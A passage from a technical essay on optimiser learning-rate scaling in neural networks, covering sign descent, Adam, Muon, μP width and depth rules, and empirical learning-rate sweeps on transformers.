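where x is the input, p the probability of the correct answer, vᵢ the neuron's output weight and φ′ᵢ the slope of its activation function. The output weights start with random signs, so the blocks look random too. But the gradient for neuron i is proportional to vᵢφ′ᵢx, with the same random sign in it. In sᵀHs the signs cancel in pairs, and on one example no cross term between neurons is negative.

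The agreement weakens over many examples because a single sign vector has to serve for all of them, so whether the cross terms add up depends on how much the gradients of different examples agree. The entries of a Hessian can still add up along the update even if their signs look random. These papers plot absolute values, which cannot rule this out.

### Noise in the signs

An optimiser that estimates the gradient from a small batch gets some of the signs wrong. Let m be the fraction of signs that are right minus the fraction that are wrong, so m is 1 if all are right, 0.1 if 45% are wrong, and 0 if half are wrong. Noise multiplies the expected gain from the slopes by m. If the mistakes are independent between parameters, it multiplies each expected cross term by m², because a cross term keeps its sign only when both estimated signs are right or both are wrong. The diagonal terms don't change,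 because any sign squared is 1.

For the Hessian whose entries all add up, the limit for the expected loss becomes

2mγ / (h(1 + m²N))

With a million parameters and γ = h, this gives:

| m | Share of wrong signs | One-step limit | Best expected drop in loss, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.000002 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.00002 | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 49.5% | 0.0002 | 99% |
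| 0.001 | 49.95% | 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 49.995% | 0.0002 | 1% |

Noise at first raises the limit, by a factor of 500 in this example, because it weakens the cross terms faster than it weakens the gain. Even with 49.5% of the signs wrong, a step at the ideal rate achieves almost the full drop in expected loss. Once m is below about 1/√N, the diagonal dominates, the limit is close to 2mγ/h, and N affects it only through m.

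Assuming independent mistakes is optimistic, though, because all the slopes come from the same batch of examples. On the rank-one loss, an error in the estimate of u reverses all N signs together, so the cross terms stay the same size while the gain shrinks. The limit is then m times its noise-free value and still falls as 1/N. Real networks presumably have both shared and independent errors. Averaging gradients over steps, as Adam does, raises m. Increasing the batch size B also raises m, roughly as √B while noise dominates, which is one starting point for batch-size rules.

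### Measurements of real Hessians

*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* measures how close a Hessian is to being diagonal with the ratio

ρ = (sum of |Hᵢᵢ|) / (sum of all |Hᵢⱼ|)

ρ is 1 for a diagonal matrix and 1/N when all entries have the same size. For a Hessian without negative curvature, the paper proves that the worst-case curvature of a sign step is at most the sum of the eigenvalues divided by ρ. If the N diagonal entries all have size h, this bound is hN for a diagonal Hessian and hN² for one whose entries are all the same size. If ρ stays constant as models grow, worst-case curvature can grow no faster than the sum of the eigenvalues.

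The paper tested this on artificial quadratics. It rotated the directions of curvature away from the parameter axes while keeping the eigenvalues fixed. This increased the worst-case curvature and slowed sign descent, but would leave gradient descent unaffected. For neural networks, the paper relies on earlier work that found some degree of diagonal concentration. "Some degree" is too vague to determine the exponent, because a ρ of 0.01 in every model and a ρ that falls as 1/N have opposite implications.

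Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, measured the sum of all |Hᵢⱼ|, the (1,1)-norm, in trained networks. This sum is the value sᵀHs would take if no entries cancelled, so the curvature along a sign step cannot exceed it. To estimate it without writing out the matrix, they multiplied the Hessian by random vectors drawn from a heavy-tailed (Cauchy) distribution. The median absolute value of each coordinate across these products estimates the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row.

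One experiment used a quadratic in 1,000 dimensions. Rotating it left the eigenvalues unchanged but raised the (1,1)-norm per parameter from 0.012 to 2.6. After 100 steps with tuned learning rates, sign descent reached a loss of 0.00022 on the original quadratic and 0.0098 on the rotated one. So the final loss of sign descent can differ more than fortyfold between two problems with the same dimension and the same largest eigenvalue.

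For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained with Adam, the norm per parameter was 2.35. Rotating the parameter space before training, so that each coordinate mixed many of the original weights, raised it to 14.37. Tripling the peak learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.0018 improved ordinary Adam but made rotated Adam worse. AdaSGD, a variant with one shared scale for all parameters, failed completely at the higher rate. The relative increase in the norm was far larger in ResNet18, an image classifier, where rotation raised it from 0.0036 per parameter to 0.99.

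These results are good evidence that the ordinary coordinates of a network suit sign-like steps, and that cross terms limit the learning rate when they grow. They don't give an exponent for scaling with model size, because they include GPT-2 at only one size. A model ten times as large would have a norm per parameter of about 24 if the entries stayed the same size and their number per row grew in proportion to N. The norm per parameter would be about 2.35 if each parameter interacted strongly with a fixed number of others. Even at 24, the entries could still cancel, because the norm ignores their signs.

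*A Tale of Two Geometries* (2025) bases its guarantees for Adam itself on a somewhat different measure, called "adaptive smoothness". This is the smallest possible sum of the entries of a diagonal matrix that bounds the Hessian's curvature in every direction. When curvature is never negative, adaptive smoothness is at least as large as the worst-case curvature for sign descent, so it permits no larger steps. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) finds that the adaptive-smoothness theory fails to explain Adam's advantage even on a simple model that learns only how frequent each token is.

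Measuring the curvature along actual updates avoids these loose bounds. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces one such measure, critical sharpness, which takes fewer than ten forward passes and no Hessian calculations. The paper used it to show curvature rising during training in a 7-billion-parameter model. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* covers models of 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion parameters. In its 130-million-parameter runs, the curvature along Muon's updates settled well below the worst case for updates of that kind at all four learning rates tested.

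That supports the view that worst-case curvature is too pessimistic, though Muon is not a sign method. The curvature in those runs also settled at a level that depended on the learning rate, which makes model sizes harder to compare. If larger models train at lower rates, a difference in curvature between them and smaller models may partly reflect the rates the engineers chose.

### Models with an exact answer

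In a few simplified models, theorists can work out how the best learning rate for a whole training run depends on dimension. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, study a model that predicts the next token from the current one. With a vocabulary of d tokens, the model is a d × d table of N = d² weights. The loss is quadratic, its Hessian is exactly diagonal and the gradients have no noise. Token frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the kth most common token has frequency proportional to 1/k.

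Sign descent moves each weight towards its target by η per step, then oscillates around it. Most token pairs are rare, so most targets are almost zero and fitting them barely reduces the error, yet each weight still ends up about η/2 from its target. For each current token, the d weights together add about dη²/4 to the error, compared with a starting error of order 1/(log d)². Keeping the two in proportion requires η to fall roughly as 1/(√d log d), which is the paper's rate when the number of steps grows as √d. A grid search on synthetic data agreed with this rate.

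Apart from the logarithm, the best learning rate scales as N^(−1/4). Increasing the vocabulary from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies the number of weights by 10,000 and divides the best learning rate by about 17. This model has no cross terms, so the rate falls entirely because sign descent moves more and more weights for little benefit.

A diagonal Hessian can even produce the full 1/N rule. In *Exact Risk Curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions*, Xiao, Marshall and colleagues (2025) analyse linear regression with N weights and one fresh example per step. They set the learning rate to a constant divided by N and describe this scaling as critical because it balances progress and noise. The scaling holds for independent input features of variance 1, for which the Hessian is the identity matrix.

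The reason is noise in the gradients. The total distance from the starting weights to the solution stays fixed as N grows, so each true slope is about 1/√N in size. The noise in a single example's gradient is much larger, so the agreement m is also about 1/√N. Summed over N parameters, the expected gain per step is η times a constant, while curvature adds η²N/2 to the loss. Balancing the two gives η ∝ 1/N. With exact gradients, m would be 1, the gain would grow as √N, and the one-step limit would fall only as 1/√N.

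Without errors in the training targets, and at a constant learning rate η, their formula for the final error in this case reduces to

π²η²N²/32

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold at the same learning rate therefore increases the final error a hundredfold. Errors in the targets make the gradient signs even less reliable and lower the best learning rate further, but they don't change its exponent. The predicted loss curves matched simulations with 500 weights and followed runs on image and movie-review data reasonably well.

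*Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* extends this kind of analysis to features of unequal importance. One constant, α, sets how quickly the features' variances decline, and another, β, how quickly the target's dependence on them declines. The paper then chooses the model size, the number of steps and a constant learning rate together, to minimise the loss for a given amount of computation. The exponent depends on α and β:

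| Feature decay α | Target decay β | Exponent of the best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | below 0.5 | −(β + 1/2), between −1/2 and −1 |
| below 0.5 | above 0.5 | −1 |
| above 0.5 | below 0.5 | −(α + β), steeper than −1/2 and sometimes than −1 |
| above 0.5 | above 0.5 | steeper than −1; for example −1.25 at α = β = 1 |

The number of parameters is only one cause of the steep exponents. At a constant rate, signSGD also leaves an error that never decays, and larger models are trained to a lower loss, so this error has to be smaller for them. For α above 0.5, an exponent of −1/2 would only keep the error constant as the model grows. A schedule that lowers the rate towards the end of training also reduces this error, so the table's exponents should not carry over directly to the peak rate of a scheduled run. The paper conjectures that Adam follows the same loss law, and its Adam experiments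 agree with the predicted exponents for loss and model size.

All of these models are linear, and the two regression analyses use a single example per step, whereas language models train on batches of many sequences. Their exponents also depend on how the inputs are scaled. In the regression of Xiao and colleagues, dividing every input feature by √N and multiplying every weight by √N leaves the predictions unchanged. The gradient signs also stay the same, but the weights must move √N times as far, so the best learning rate rises by the same factor and its exponent changes from −1 to −1/2.

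## Why layer width, and not total parameter count, sets the learning rate

The third premise of the 1/N rule is that the typical slope γ and the typical Hessian entry h stay fixed as the model grows. In a neural network, both depend on layer width, which changes the exponent.

### One sign step in one layer

A hidden layer multiplies a vector x of n activations (the numbers that the previous layer passes on) by an n × n matrix W. Its output i is the sum of Wᵢⱼxⱼ over all j. Suppose the activations have a typical size of 1 at every width, which is roughly what normalisation layers ensure, and let δᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to output i. For a single training example, the slope for the weight Wᵢⱼ is δᵢxⱼ. A matrix of this form, a column times a row, is an outer product. The sign of a product is the product of the signs, so the signs form an outer product too, and a sign step changes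 Wᵢⱼ by −η sign(δᵢ) sign(xⱼ). Output i then changes by

−η sign(δᵢ) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

The terms in this sum don't cancel, because each weight's update follows the sign of its input, so every term has the same sign. The sum is about n, so the output changes by about ηn. Keeping that change constant as the width n grows requires η ∝ 1/n. At fixed depth, the total parameter count N grows as n², so this is equivalent to η ∝ N^(−1/2).

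The initial weights have random signs, so a sum of n products grows only as √n, and a typical weight size of 1/√n keeps the outputs near 1. At a width of 4,096, this size is about 0.016. A coordinated change of only 0.00024 in each weight, 64 times smaller, can alter the outputs by as much as the initial weights contribute.

With more than one example in the batch, the gradient is a sum of outer products, and its sign is generally not an outer product. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which worked out the width rules for Adam, argues that the factor of n remains. Each entry of Adam's update is a function of some numbers belonging to output i and others belonging to input j. If that function is correlated with xⱼ, the average of their product over j approaches a non-zero value as n grows, so the sum grows in proportion to n. Without correlation, the sum grows only as √n, and the learning rate could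 fall as 1/√n, which is an exponent of −1/4 in total parameter count.

The argument assumes the width is much larger than the amount of training, whereas real batches contain far more tokens than a layer has units. Suppose a batch held B unrelated examples. Each would agree only slightly with the signs of the combined gradient, and the coordinated part of its output change would be about 0.8ηn/√B, compared with a random part of about η√n. The coordinated part would be larger only if n exceeded about 1.6B. With a million tokens and a width of 4,096, it would be about a twentieth of the random part. But tokens in real text are far from unrelated, and their activations share many directions, so the output change must grow with width at a rate between √n and n. Everett, Xiao and colleagues measured intermediate values in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024).

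### The one-step limit with realistic entry sizes

The formula for the one-step limit, 2‖g‖₁/(sᵀHs), gives the same width rule when we use the right sizes for the entries of g and H. Suppose the network has a single output f = aᵀWx, where a is a list of n output weights, and the loss has slope and curvature of about 1 with respect to f. The slope with respect to Wᵢⱼ is then aᵢxⱼ, and the Hessian entry for the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is aᵢxⱼaₖxₗ.

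If the output weights have size 1/n, the gradient entries have size 1/n and the Hessian entries 1/n². There are n² weights and n⁴ Hessian entries, so

‖g‖₁ ≈ n² × 1/n = n

sᵀHs ≈ n⁴ × 1/n² = n²

and the limit is 2n/n² = 2/n. All n⁴ curvature terms are positive, as in the worst case of the original argument. The exponent is −1/2 anyway, because ‖g‖₁ grows as √N and sᵀHs as N, where the argument assumed N and N². So the formula for the limit stands, and the premise of fixed entry sizes is what fails.

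Other sizes for the output weights give other exponents. The last column is for a width of 1,000, or a million weights.

| Size of output weights | Gradient entries | Hessian entries | Initial output | One-step limit | Exponent in N | Limit at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 1/n | 1/n² | 1/√n | 2/n | −1/2 | 0.002 |
| 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n | 1 | 2/n^(3/2) | −3/4 | 0.00006 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | √n | 2/n² | −1 | 0.000002 |

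The 1/N rule appears in the last row, where the entries keep their size as the network widens. This requires output weights that don't shrink with width, which makes the untrained network's output grow as √n. Nobody initialises networks this way, because a language model of width 4,096 would start with token scores of magnitude around 64 and put nearly all the probability on one token before seeing any text.

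The middle row is the usual initialisation, and its exponent is steeper than the width rule's. At η = 1/n, each hidden unit moves by about 1 in the direction of its output weight's sign, so the movements add up in the output to the sum of |aᵢ|, which is √n. Keeping the output change near 1 therefore limits each hidden unit to a change of 1/√n, and the hidden features of a very wide network hardly move. Smaller output weights allow the hidden units and the output to both change by about 1, so the hidden layer's learning-rate exponent depends on how the output layer is initialised.

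That conclusion assumes that the movements of the hidden units align with the initial output weights, as they do on the first step for a single example. Everett and colleagues identify this assumption as the core of the theoretical case for shrinking the output weights, and they relax it. If the movements were unrelated to the output weights, their effects would add up to about 1 instead of √n, and a rate of 1/n would also work with the usual initialisation.

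The first row also shows how Adam and plain gradient descent differ. For gradient descent, ‖g‖₂² and gᵀHg are both about 1 at every width, so the limit on its learning rate is constant. The gradient entries already shrink as 1/n, and the step shrinks with them. As Liu and Gu (2026) point out in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, Adam divides this shrinkage out, so its learning rate has to account only for the number of terms in the sum.

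In *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I*, Xu, Li and Lu (2026) extended the curvature argument to whole networks of fixed depth. They measure an update by the largest output change it can cause, relative to the mean absolute value of the inputs. In this measure, a sign step on n inputs has size ηn. They also prove a bound on the curvature that does not depend on width. Keeping ηn constant is therefore safe at every width, which again gives η ∝ 1/n. The proof assumes bounded weights and smooth activation functions, and like the earlier smoothness bounds, it does not rule out higher rates.

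### The rules of μP

The maximal update parametrisation, μP, turns these calculations into a recipe. Its aim is that activations keep a size of about 1, and that every layer's weights change the network as much as they can without making anything grow with width. Earlier work had derived it for SGD, and *Tensor Programs V* added the rules for Adam:

| Weights | Typical initial size | Adam learning rate |
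|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, biases, normalisation weights | constant | constant |
| Hidden matrices | 1/√n | ∝ 1/n |
| Output layer | 1/n | ∝ 1/n |

For each hidden matrix, n is the number of inputs to that matrix, called its fan-in. The second matrix of a feed-forward block usually has a fan-in of four times the model's width.

The embedding table is an exception because its input is one-hot, a vector with a 1 marking the current token and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the table by this vector selects one column. A sign step changes each entry of that column by η, with no sum over n, so the rate can stay the same at every width. The same holds for biases and normalisation weights, which have a single constant input. The output layer sums over n activations, so its rate falls as 1/n.

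The standard parametrisation uses one learning rate for all parameters, so that rate is a compromise between them. *Tensor Programs V* tracked transformers of several widths over their first four Adam steps. Under the standard parametrisation, the changes in the output scores and attention scores grew with width, while the changes in the word embeddings did not. A global rate low enough to keep the score changes small in a wide model leaves its embeddings almost untrained. This explains why, in the paper's experiments, a width-8,192 transformer under the standard parametrisation did worse than its μP counterpart even with a tuned global rate.

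μP also changes attention. A transformer compares a query vector with a key vector by their dot product, which it normally divides by √d, where d is their length. That is right for unrelated vectors. Training makes queries and keys correlated, so the dot product grows as d, and μP divides by d.

Published versions of the rules can look contradictory because a layer's learning-rate exponent depends on how the layer is written, just as rescaling the features changed the exponent in the linear regression above. Multiplying a layer's output by a constant θ while dividing both its initial weights and its Adam learning rate by θ leaves training unchanged. An engineer can therefore give the output layer initial weights of constant size and a constant learning rate, provided the model divides the layer's output by n. This form also lets a model use one table for both embeddings and output.

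New architectures need their own derivations. Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. For r query heads per set, *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a rate proportional to (1 + √r)/(2n) for the key and value matrices. With r = 8, this is nearly twice the ordinary hidden rate. Under the original rules, activation sizes in these models passed the usual check, but the best rate still shifted with the number of key-value heads. Liu and Gu studied Gated Delta Networks, which replace attention with a recurrent memory, and found that the matrices controlling the memory's gates need a rate of 1/√n.

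The weight decay coefficient has to change when the learning rate does. At each step, PyTorch's AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. If η falls as 1/n with λ fixed, the decay weakens as models get wider, so Chickering and colleagues raise λ in proportion to n for hidden matrices.

### The first experiments with μP

If μP is right, the best base learning rate (the constant in front of these powers of n) is the same for narrow and wide models. An engineer can then tune a small model and copy its settings to a wider one, which *Tensor Programs V* calls μTransfer. The paper first varied only the width. For a small image classifier trained with SGD, the best rate under the standard parametrisation shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192, but it stayed the same under μP. Transformers trained with Adam on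 WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, showed the same contrast.

Larger tests compared μTransfer with direct tuning or with published settings:

| Target model | Small model used for tuning | With μTransfer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation, 40 million parameters | 4 million | median BLEU 35.33 | 35.00 with direct tuning at equal cost |
| English–German translation, 211 million | 15 million | median BLEU 26.34 | 25.69, best of three direct-tuning trials at equal cost |
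| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | test loss 1.683 | 1.731 with published settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | validation loss 1.98 | 2.03 with published settings |

BLEU measures translation quality, and higher scores are better. In the first three tests, the authors also copied the small model's settings without μP, and training diverged every time.

The GPT-3 test is the most relevant to the 1/N rule. The small and large models had the same depth but widths of 256 and 4,096, so the large one had 168 times as many parameters. μP divided the hidden learning rate by 16 and left the embedding rate alone, whereas the 1/N rule would have divided every rate by 168. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run, and the resulting model was comparable to the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. The loss comparison is not like for like, because the retrained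 baseline mistakenly used a different method of encoding token positions and the μP model ran at higher numerical precision after repeated divergences. The test shows that a rate 16 times lower trains a good model at this size, but not that the best exponent is exactly −1/2.

A less famous experiment in the same paper isolates width better. It recorded which learning rates made two-layer transformers of increasing width unstable under the standard parametrisation. It then gave a μP transformer of width 256 the scaling that a wider standard model would have had. To imitate a width of 8,192, for example, μP's rule multiplies the small model's hidden learning rate by 32 and scales its output to match. The narrow model became unstable at the same nominal rates as the wide one. The paper also describes a real training run in which a width-8,192 model diverged partway through. A width-256 copy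 reproduced the failure, and attention scores had blown up in both models. A small network can thus have a large network's instability with far fewer parameters, and the conversion factor between their learning rates is the ratio of their widths. Under a 1/N rule, that factor would have been about 1,000 instead of 32.

The authors reported that transfer worked reliably only above a width of about 256, a batch of 32 sequences and 5,000 steps. Settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, did not transfer. The method is useful only because the best learning rate settles at widths where the loss is still improving, and the authors could not explain why this happens.

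### Muon and the size of an update

The width rule can be stated compactly using the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) show in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* that μP is equivalent to giving each weight matrix and each of its updates a spectral norm proportional to √(fan-out/fan-in), where fan-out is the number of outputs and fan-in is the number of inputs. For a square hidden matrix, this ratio is 1, so the required norm does not change with width.

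The spectral norm of an n × n matrix with entries of ±1 depends on how the signs are arranged. If the matrix is the outer product of two sign vectors, each of length √n, its norm is √n × √n = n, and it stretches the input that produced it by that full factor. If the signs are random, the norm is about 2√n, because no input lines up with all the rows. Muon sets the singular values of its update to 1, so the update's norm is 1 at every width. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) notes that a step with learning rate η then changes the layer's output by at most η times the length of the input.

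| Update to an n × n matrix | Typical entry | Spectral norm | Rate for a constant norm | Exponent in N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs from one example | 1 | n | ∝ 1/n | −1/2 |
| Random signs | 1 | about 2√n | ∝ 1/√n | −1/4 |
| Muon | 1/√n | 1 | constant | 0 |
| Muon rescaled to Adam's entry size | 0.2 | 0.2√n | ∝ 1/√n | −1/4 |

By this measure, Muon's learning rate therefore need not fall as width grows. For matrices that aren't square, *Dion* (2025), which presents a related optimiser for training on many machines, multiplies the orthogonalised update by √(fan-out/fan-in), so that one base learning rate should work for every model size. Xu and colleagues caution that although a bounded norm limits how far the outputs move, the curvature that Muon encounters can still grow as √n in the worst case.

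Many implementations lose this advantage. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) presents adjusting the update's scale as one of two techniques crucial for large models. *MeqMuon* (2026) expresses this as multiplying the update for an m × n matrix by ρ√max(m, n), with ρ at about 0.2 to match AdamW. This lets an engineer reuse AdamW's learning rate and schedule. But for a square matrix it raises the update's norm from 1 to 0.2√n, which is 6.4 at a width of 1,024 and 25.6 at 16,384. Keeping the norm of each step constant therefore requires a learning rate four times lower at the larger width. Fully aligned Adam updates would need one 16 times lower, so the two optimisers could not share a learning rate at both widths.

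*AdaMuon* also rescales each entry by its own recent size, as Adam does. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) calculates that this brings back the full 1/n rule. The orthogonalised gradient of one example is still an outer product, and making all its entries the same size makes it close to a sign matrix.

The entry sizes in the table are idealised. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) derives the same formula, which predicts a 32-fold difference between AdamW's and Muon's entries at a width of 1,024 and equal learning rates, but the difference measured in the paper's fine-tuning runs was at most about twofold. Muon also orthogonalises only approximately, by applying a polynomial to the matrix several times. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026) show in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* that after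 five rounds of a common polynomial, a singular value that started below 0.003 of the matrix's overall size is still below 0.1 instead of reaching 1. In their models, which ranged from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the singular values shrank as the models grew, roughly as N^(−0.25) in most layers and as steeply as N^(−0.96) in some late ones. In a large enough model, five rounds would leave many directions of those late layers nearly unused. The norm would still be about 1, but the typical entry would be smaller than 1/√n, and a fixed rescaling factor would no longer bring it up to 0.2.

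### Depth

Real models grow deeper as well as wider. In a transformer, each block adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream, so a network with L blocks adds up L contributions. The sum is about √L times the size of one contribution if they are random, as at initialisation, and about L times if they are coordinated updates. *Tensor Programs V* had no theory for depth. It found that learning rates transferred across depth if the transformer normalised the input of each block, but the best initial weight size did not transfer.

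Later work multiplies each block's contribution by a factor α that shrinks with depth. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, show that the right α depends on how many matrices a block contains. If a block has one matrix and its update has norm u, the update contributes αu. In a network of L blocks, αu must be about 1/L for the total to stay constant as depth grows. Depth-μP meets this condition by setting both α and u to 1/√L.

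Transformer blocks multiply at least two matrices in a row. The effect of updating one of them is αuw, and the joint effect of updating both is αu². For both effects to be about 1/L, u must equal w and αw² must be 1/L. Setting w = 1 gives α = 1/L and u = 1, a scheme called CompleteP. Under Depth-μP, the joint effect would add up to only 1/√L over the whole network, so it would fade as the network got deeper. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues with GPT-2-style models, the CompleteP rules kept the best learning rate stable as width and depth grew, while Depth-μP and the standard parametrisation often failed to. Chickering and colleagues derive the same depth scaling by applying the norm condition to a whole block instead of to each matrix.

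Under CompleteP, hidden-layer updates have norm 1, which requires an Adam learning rate proportional to 1/n at any depth. The parameter count N scales as n²L, so if depth L grows in proportion to width n, N grows as n³ and this rate falls as N^(−1/3). Depth-μP makes smaller updates and needs a rate proportional to 1/(n√L), which falls as N^(−1/2). Many transformers have no multiplier α. If the L coordinated updates in such a model simply add up and the residual stream keeps its size, the rate must fall as 1/(nL), or N^(−2/3). This is the steepest of the three declines, but it is still slower than 1/N.

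## Tests of the one-over-width rule in real networks

The 1/n rule requires alignment, meaning that the n products that make up each change in a layer's output add up instead of cancelling. Several groups have measured how far this holds in real training runs, with thousands of steps and large batches, and have compared the rule with the best learning rates found in sweeps.

### How alignment sets the exponent

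When a step changes every weight by η in a network of width n, each output changes by about ηnᵃ, so the learning rate must fall as n^(−a). The alignment exponent a is 1 with full alignment, 1/2 with none, and in between with partial alignment. At a width of 4,096, each output changes by about 4,096η for a = 1, 512η for a = 3/4 and 64η for a = 1/2.

Everett and colleagues tracked alignment during training at widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. They compared the size of each layer's output with the typical sizes of its weights and inputs, and expressed the result as a power of width. The exponent started at 0.5, as expected when random weights are unrelated to the data. With Adam, it then rose in the feed-forward layers but never exceeded 0.8. In the output layer, it peaked between 0.7 and 0.8 under the standard parametrisation and above 0.9 under μP, where it later fell to a moderate level.

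This measure isn't quite the quantity in the theory, because it uses a layer's current weights, which mix the random initial values with all the updates so far. A reading of 0.75 also doesn't necessarily imply a width exponent of −3/4. If an eighth of the full sum survived at every width, output changes would still grow in proportion to the width n, and the learning rate would still have to fall as 1/n, but the measure would read 0.70 at a width of 1,024 and 0.75 at 4,096. A drift that small is hard to see in values that move so much within a single run. Sweeps over the learning rate test the exponent more directly.

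### Sweeps up to 26.8 billion parameters

Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of 8-layer transformers at fourteen widths from 128 to 16,384, with 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each model was trained without weight decay for 50,000 steps, with batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, and neighbouring learning rates in a sweep differed by at most a factor of 1.41.

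With Adam, the standard parametrisation and one learning rate for all layers, the best rate fell as n^(−0.95), a law that divides the rate by about 100 over this range of widths. The parameter count grows about 2,700-fold over the same range, so the 1/N rule would have divided the rate by about 2,700.

They then gave each type of layer its own rule. With a constant rate for the embeddings and 1/n for the hidden and output layers, the best base rate hardly changed with width (an exponent of −0.05). With 1/√n for the hidden and output layers, which assumes no alignment, the best base rate fell with width, with an exponent between −0.58 and −0.69 for three parametrisations, including the standard one and μP. Adding the −0.5 already in the rule gives a total exponent between −1.1 and −1.2 for the hidden layers. The sweeps therefore support a rule close to 1/n, although measured alignment stayed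 well short of complete.

The final losses say much less about the exponent. The table shows them for the 26.8-billion-parameter models, with tuned constants for each layer type.

| Rule for the learning rate | Standard | μP |
|---|---|---|
| One exponent for all layers | 2.590 | 2.614 |
| Per layer, full alignment | 2.572 | 2.599 |
| Per layer, no alignment | 2.575 | 2.590 |

The differences between the last two rows are small and go in opposite directions. This is partly because the base rate was retuned at every width, which corrects most of the error from a wrong exponent. The standard parametrisation with per-layer rates also beat μP, and a 15.3-billion-parameter standard model (2.594) did slightly better than even the largest μP model under full-alignment rates. Everett and colleagues argue that the 6.7-billion-parameter comparison in *Tensor Programs V* favoured μP, because only the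 μP model had per-layer rates and tuned constants.

Adam's steps could also shrink with width for an unrelated reason. Gradients get smaller as models widen, while the constant ε in Adam's denominator stays fixed and may eventually dominate it. In these experiments, making ε much smaller or removing it made no difference to the loss under the standard parametrisation or μP, so ε is unlikely to explain the −0.95.

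The length of training changes the exponent. The theory assumes a fixed number of steps, but engineers usually train larger models on more data. When each model trained on 20 tokens per non-embedding parameter, the exponent for Adam with a single learning rate steepened from its fixed-step value of −0.95 to −1.18. The exponent steepened for every combination of three optimisers and four parametrisations, by a median of 0.46. For a model 16 times as wide, the Adam exponent of −0.95 would set the rate almost twice as high as −1.18 would.

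### Why the standard parametrisation tolerates high rates

An exponent near −1 is puzzling under the standard parametrisation, because the one-step limit for Adam's hidden layers fell as n^(−3/2) with the usual output weights. It fell that fast because the movements of the hidden units aligned with the initial output weights and made the token scores grow. Everett and colleagues dropped the assumption of alignment. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) argues that the alignment is real but that the loss function makes it mostly harmless.

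They measured the effect of weight updates separately from the effect of changed activations passing through the initial weights. In transformers trained with AdamW for about 2,000 batches, alignment often declined during training but depended little on width. Its width exponents were much closer to 0 than to the −0.5 that would have explained the high learning rates. The initial output weights also stayed aligned with the changes in the hidden units' activations, so the output scores should grow with width.

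Language models use the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The slope with respect to a token's score is that token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one, so it cannot exceed 1 in size, however large the scores become. With squared error, the slope is the output minus the target, so large outputs cause large gradients, which cause larger steps and still larger outputs.

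For feed-forward networks trained with SGD under the standard parametrisation, Haas and colleagues prove that this difference changes the exponent:

| Learning rate for SGD | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n or lower | stable, but hidden features hardly change | stable, but hidden features hardly change |
| between 1/n and 1/√n | diverges | scores grow with width; gradients and activations stay bounded |
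| 1/√n | diverges | as above, and hidden layers learn equally fast at every width |
| above 1/√n | diverges | diverges |

In their sweeps on handwritten digits, the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√n under cross-entropy and 1/n under squared error, as predicted. They also tested whether early spikes in the loss might flatten the curvature and make higher rates safe. In a simple linear network with squared error, the highest stable rate still fell as 1/n, so spikes alone were not enough.

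Haas and colleagues outline a similar argument for Adam. At η ∝ 1/n, the hidden layers remain stable and learn at every width, but the scores grow as √n. Preventing that growth would require η ∝ n^(−3/2). Cross-entropy therefore raises the limit on the learning rate from n^(−3/2) to 1/n, or from N^(−3/4) to N^(−1/2) in terms of N.

In their sweeps on transformers of up to 1.4 billion parameters, with Adam and one learning rate for all layers, the best rate fell even more slowly with width, roughly as 1/√n. Removing the trainable scale factors from the normalisation layers moved the exponent towards −1. The best rate for these factors doesn't fall with width, and a single global rate has to suit both them and the hidden matrices.

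Trainable scale factors can't be the whole explanation, because the models behind the −0.95 exponent had them too. One difference is that Haas and colleagues used weight decay, which can alter the learning-rate exponent considerably. The best rate can also fall with width when the highest stable rate does not, as happened on image data under the per-layer recipe of Everett and colleagues.

### The embedding layer

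Embedding weights are another group whose rate should not shrink with width. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested how much this matters. They started from a standard parametrisation in which every layer's rate falls as 1/n. μP makes four changes to it: a constant embedding rate, a constant normalisation-layer rate, smaller initial output weights, and a different scaling of attention scores. Kalra and Barkeshli trained transformers with AdamW under all 16 combinations of these changes.

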